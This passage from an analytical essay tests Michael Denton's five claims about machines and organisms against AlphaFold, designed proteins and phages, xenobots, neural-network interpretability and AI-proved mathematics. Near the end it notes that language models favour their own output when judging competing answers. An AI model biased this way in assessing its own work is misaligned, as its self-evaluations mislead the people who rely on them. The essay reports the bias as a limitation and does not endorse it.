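Seth does not cite Denton in either of his two pieces, and the 2025 article does not cite Dreyfus. Seth takes the idea of self-production from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, so the resemblance to Denton is not evidence that Denton influenced him.

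Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on the 2025 article, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Seth uses the governor of a steam engine, which regulates the engine's speed continuously with spinning weights and a valve, to show that a system can do its job without computing anything. But the governor is not alive, so being continuous and non-computational cannot be what distinguishes living things. Self-production is a better candidate, though its link to consciousness is only partly convincing. It may help explain why hunger feels bad, but it is harder to see why the experience of blue should require a metabolism.

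Even if Kleiner is right, it does not follow that computers can be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that Seth distinguishes the claim that computation is not sufficient for consciousness from the claim that life is necessary for it. He thinks the first claim alone would very probably rule out conscious digital computers. So Denton could be wrong about what makes organisms special and still be right about computers, though for a reason closer to Searle's than to his own.

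A commenter in the forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* challenges the first claim with the example of a simulated calculator, which does add and multiply. Seth already accepts that simulating a computation is the same as carrying it out. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like addition, which a simulation can perform, or more like rain, which it can only represent. Another commenter leans towards addition but admits they have never seen a compelling argument for that view.

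## How has it fared against AlphaFold, protein design and large neural networks?

No experiment has yet settled whether a computer simulating a brain would be conscious. Denton's five checkable claims are easier to judge, and the one about predicting proteins has had the clearest test.

### Predicting a protein's shape

Claim 1 was that nobody could infer a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, did so for most of the proteins in CASP14, a round of a biennial contest. The organisers choose proteins whose structures laboratories have recently worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains how the program works.

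AlphaFold takes a protein's amino acid sequence and searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart along the chain, so the related sequences contain clues about which parts end up next to each other. The program can also use known structures of similar proteins, if there are any.

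It then builds two tables. One holds the related sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain, which comes to 22,500 entries for a chain of 150. The network updates both tables 48 times, using each to correct the other. It also checks the pairs against one another in triangles, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart. A final stage turns the table of pairs into a structure. It starts with all the amino acids at the same point, treats them as unconnected, and moves and rotates each one into place. The program then feeds the result back in and repeats the process a few times.

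DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results, rather than giving it a list of folding rules. Training adjusted the network until its predicted atom positions were close to the measured ones. At CASP14, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

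Researchers have since moved on to harder problems. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. The assessors of CASP16, held the same year, considered the folding of single protein domains nearly solved, though large complexes and proteins that change shape remained difficult.

So claim 1 is false as a statement about what science can do. Denton had reason to expect this from his own work in biology. He and Craig Marshall had already traced the basic folds to physical laws in a 2001 note in Nature, quoted in the blog post *Protein Folds* (2005). If they were right, the relation between sequence and shape was regular enough for somebody to find eventually.

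But AlphaFold's success does not show that proteins are modular. If each stretch of the chain had a fixed shape, a program could look up the stretches and join them. AlphaFold 2 needs the table of pairs because the position of each part depends on the others. Jumper and colleagues also looked at the structures the network would have produced at intermediate stages. For a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the network rearranged the coils and strands many times and reached its final structure only near the end. These are stages in a calculation, and the real protein need not fold in that order. The program was also much less accurate on proteins that owe their shape mainly to contact with other chains, roughly as one would expect from Denton's holism.

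Denton's reported guess that a solution was a decade away was too optimistic. If he and Kurzweil spoke between their 1998 panel and Kurzweil's 2005 book, he expected one between 2008 and 2015. Kurzweil was right that computers would solve the problem, but he expected them to do it by simulating the forces between atoms on machines like Blue Gene. *Starting at Go*, an article on AlphaFold's success, describes how researchers gradually realised that physics alone would not give them atomic accuracy, and by about 2010 had begun to use statistics drawn from evolution. Simulation had some success in 2011, when D. E. Shaw Research folded twelve small proteins on Anton, a supercomputer built for the purpose. AlphaFold 2 could predict the structure of a chain of 384 amino acids in about a minute on a single graphics chip, but only because experimenters had spent decades working out the structures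 that DeepMind trained it on.

### Proteins without relatives, and proteins without a shape

Paul Nelson, a philosopher of biology at the Discovery Institute, objected that AlphaFold relies on related sequences and should struggle with proteins that have no known relatives. This was a fair criticism of AlphaFold 2. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences.

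Later programs have reduced the problem without removing it. ESMFold, which Meta released in 2022, can predict a protein's structure from a single sequence because its developers had trained it on millions of others. It is generally less accurate than AlphaFold 2, and it does worst on sequences unlike those in its training data. However, designers routinely use AlphaFold to check whether a new protein should fold as they intend, even though it may have no evolutionary relatives. These are rather easy cases, since designed proteins tend to be unusually stable and regular, but they show that a program can predict the shape of a protein that has no relatives.

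Claim 1 becomes much less interesting if it is defended with Nelson's objection, on the grounds that AlphaFold infers structure from many sequences and Denton was talking about one. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess CASP14, write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that a protein's sequence fully specifies its structure. If so, the related sequences only help AlphaFold to find the structure determined by the protein's own sequence.

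Lupas and colleagues' statement is too strong for some proteins. Erik Larson, a computer scientist who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, raised disordered proteins as an objection. These have no single stable shape, or take one only when they bind to a partner, so a program that returns one structure cannot describe them properly. AlphaFold usually marks such regions as low-confidence, which is useful but does not predict how they move. Newer programs such as Microsoft's BioEmu generate a range of shapes for each protein, though flexible proteins remain harder to model than rigid ones.

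Larson's objection is a good reason not to say that AI has solved protein folding in general. It lends little support to claim 1, because a disordered protein has no single structure to infer. But a protein that takes shape only when it binds to its partner, unlike a gearwheel, is a strong example of Denton's holism.

### Designing proteins and viruses

Claim 2 was that nobody had designed a new functional protein of even 100 amino acids, let alone a new virus. Within a year or so of the anthology, researchers had come close to Denton's mark. Kuhlman, Dantas and colleagues (2003), in *Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy*, described Top7, a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. It had 93 amino acids, just short of Denton's 100, and no function beyond folding. To design it, they alternated between choosing a sequence to suit the shape and adjusting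 the shape to suit the sequence, which overcame a difficulty Denton would have recognised.

Twenty years later the same laboratory, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, designed a protein that also had a function. *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* (Yeh et al., 2023) describes an enzyme of 117 amino acids that produces light from a synthetic chemical. Its fold resembles that of a natural protein family, but its sequence and the site where the reaction happens were new. The team had to screen thousands of candidates to find a few that glowed, so the process is still less reliable than designing a gearwheel. Even so, the result makes claim 2 out of date for proteins.

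The case of viruses is less clear. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used Evo, a model trained on DNA much as chatbots are trained on text, to generate whole genomes resembling that of ΦX174. This virus infects bacteria and has 11 genes, some of which overlap. The team tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

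One of the 16 genomes used a DNA-packaging protein like the one in a distant relative of ΦX174. Biologists had earlier tried to put that protein into ΦX174 by itself and failed, but the new genome combined the swap with other changes. This is close to what Denton said engineers would have to do to make a new organic form, since its parts had to suit one another from the start.

Denton's phrase was "new type of virus", and a critic could call these new versions of an old type. Like all viruses of this kind, they also need a living bacterium to copy them, and Evo learned from genomes that evolution had already tested. Still, the 16 genomes worked, though nobody had specified them gene by gene. Researchers seem to have designed new viruses, but not yet one unlike anything in nature.

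### Machines that assemble and copy themselves

Claim 3 was that no artifact of even 100 parts shows reciprocal formation. Baker's luciferase looks like a counterexample. It is an artifact with 117 parts, counting each amino acid as one, and the position of each depends on the others. Denton could reply that it is a protein and therefore not a machine. But that would narrow his claim about artifacts in general to one nobody would dispute, that things made from modular parts are modular.

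Engineers have also made limited progress with self-assembly and replication. Baker's laboratory has designed proteins that assemble themselves into hollow shells of 120 pieces, and in 2022 South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine based on one of these shells. The pieces fold before they meet and mostly keep their shapes afterwards, so the shells are modular in Denton's sense. In 2005 engineers at Cornell University built a robot from four motorised cubes that could stack more cubes into a copy of itself, but people had to make the cubes and put them within its reach.

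Xenobots, which researchers announced in 2020, are small clusters of frog cells whose shapes a computer program helped to design. The following year the same group reported that some of them could sweep loose cells into piles that developed into new xenobots. Xenobots are weak counterexamples to Denton because the researchers chose the shape, but the living frog cells supply most of the abilities he was talking about, such as healing, using energy and sticking together. None of these systems makes its own components from raw materials, as any bacterium does, so Denton's contrast between machines and living things has held up better here than in his remarks about proteins.

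### Are neural networks modular?

A trained neural network is a harder case for Denton, because it is plainly a machine and nobody designs its parts separately. It is made of simple units, usually called neurons, and numbers called weights that set how strongly one neuron affects another. Before training, the weights are random and no neuron has a particular job.

During training, a program feeds the network an example and measures the error *L* in its output. It then calculates how much the error would change if each weight *w* changed slightly, and adjusts all the weights together, each by −η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. It repeats this many times. The slope ∂*L*/∂*w* depends on the current values of the other weights, so how one neuron develops depends on the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that detects wheels is useful only if a later neuron uses its output.

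In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Denton might have disliked Amodei's comparison of training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, in which people set the conditions but do not choose the structure that results.

The weights in a neural network shape one another during training, but this may only resemble reciprocal formation. The weights stop changing when training ends, and if someone deletes half the network, the remaining weights keep their values. By contrast, the first 20 amino acids of Anfinsen's ribonuclease lose their helix when separated from the rest of the molecule. An isolated neuron keeps the same weights but loses its function, because those weights no longer detect anything.

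A further problem is that Denton had physical machines in mind, and the chips that run a network are ordinary modular devices that training does not change. The neurons also do not make one another, as Kant thought the parts of an organism do. But the parts of a protein do not make one another either, and Denton used proteins as his main example. If he counts a protein because its parts shape one another, it is hard to see why he should ignore the same thing in a network, unless he thinks the shaping has to be physical. He would then need to explain why physical shaping matters for minds.

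Researchers disagree about how mixed together concepts are inside neural networks. In an early image-recognition network, Olah's group found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons to save space. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million separate concepts in one medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may have a billion or more.

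Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who once found this evidence convincing, now thinks he and others misread it. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that a network's own neurons are understandable building blocks. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the famous neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later gave more systematic evidence that neurons have functions people can describe briefly and predict.

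Even if Cammarata is right, the neurons would not be modular in Denton's sense. A gear keeps its shape and usefulness when removed from the gearbox, but a neuron that detects V shapes does so only because of the neurons that feed into it.

### Can anyone predict a machine from its parts?

Claim 4 was that the behaviour of a machine is wholly predictable from its parts. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks in something like this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the aim as fully understanding networks by breaking them into components and working out how these interact to produce behaviour. Over the past year the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account proved difficult and partly because, Lindsey writes, the team needs to investigate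 models that are misbehaving now. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move in 2025, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes as a shift away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

Anyone with a neural network's weights can run it and see what it does, as with Kurzweil's cellular automata. But proteins are predictable in that limited sense too, and Denton needed a sense of "predictable" that applies only to machines.

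The most obvious reading of claim 4 is that an engineer who knows a machine's parts can predict what it will do. Read that way, the claim is false, and Denton's contrast between machines and organisms now looks almost backwards. A program can predict the shape of most proteins in minutes, while the people who build language models cannot predict their behaviour from the weights. The comparison is a little unfair to the engineers, since a protein's shape is much simpler than a chatbot's behaviour. Cammarata may also be right that networks are easier to understand than they seemed. But Denton's claim was about machines in general and used the word "wholly", so a partial understanding of networks would not make it true.

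### More than fast calculators?

Claim 5 was a forecast that future computers would be "wonderfully fast calculators" without conscious rational self-reflection. Yet language models were bad at calculation for some years, and djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that people were mocking them a few years ago for failing to multiply numbers reliably. By December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

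"Calculator" is a poor description of a system that can prove general theorems, though a defender of Denton might say that it is still calculating, only faster. That defence would be more plausible if the machines mostly searched through cases until they found one that broke a rule. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, looked at papers that OpenAI released in October on 372 open problems and found that only 21% of the results were counterexamples. Most were general proofs. Such a proof has to cover infinitely many cases at once, and finding one involves choosing which idea to try next, which a calculator does not do.

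The same systems still make mistakes. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's collection lost three of its proofs within days and that 14 others needed repairs, though they consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics. Language models also tend to favour their own output when judging competing answers.

That last failing bears on what Denton called rational self-reflection, if the phrase means the ability to judge and correct one's own reasoning. Models can do some of this, since they often find and fix errors in a proof or a program, but they are unreliable judges of their own work because they are biased towards it. Denton also wrote "conscious", and we can't infer much about consciousness from either the proofs or the failures, since a machine could judge its own work perfectly without experiencing anything, and conscious people often overrate their own work.
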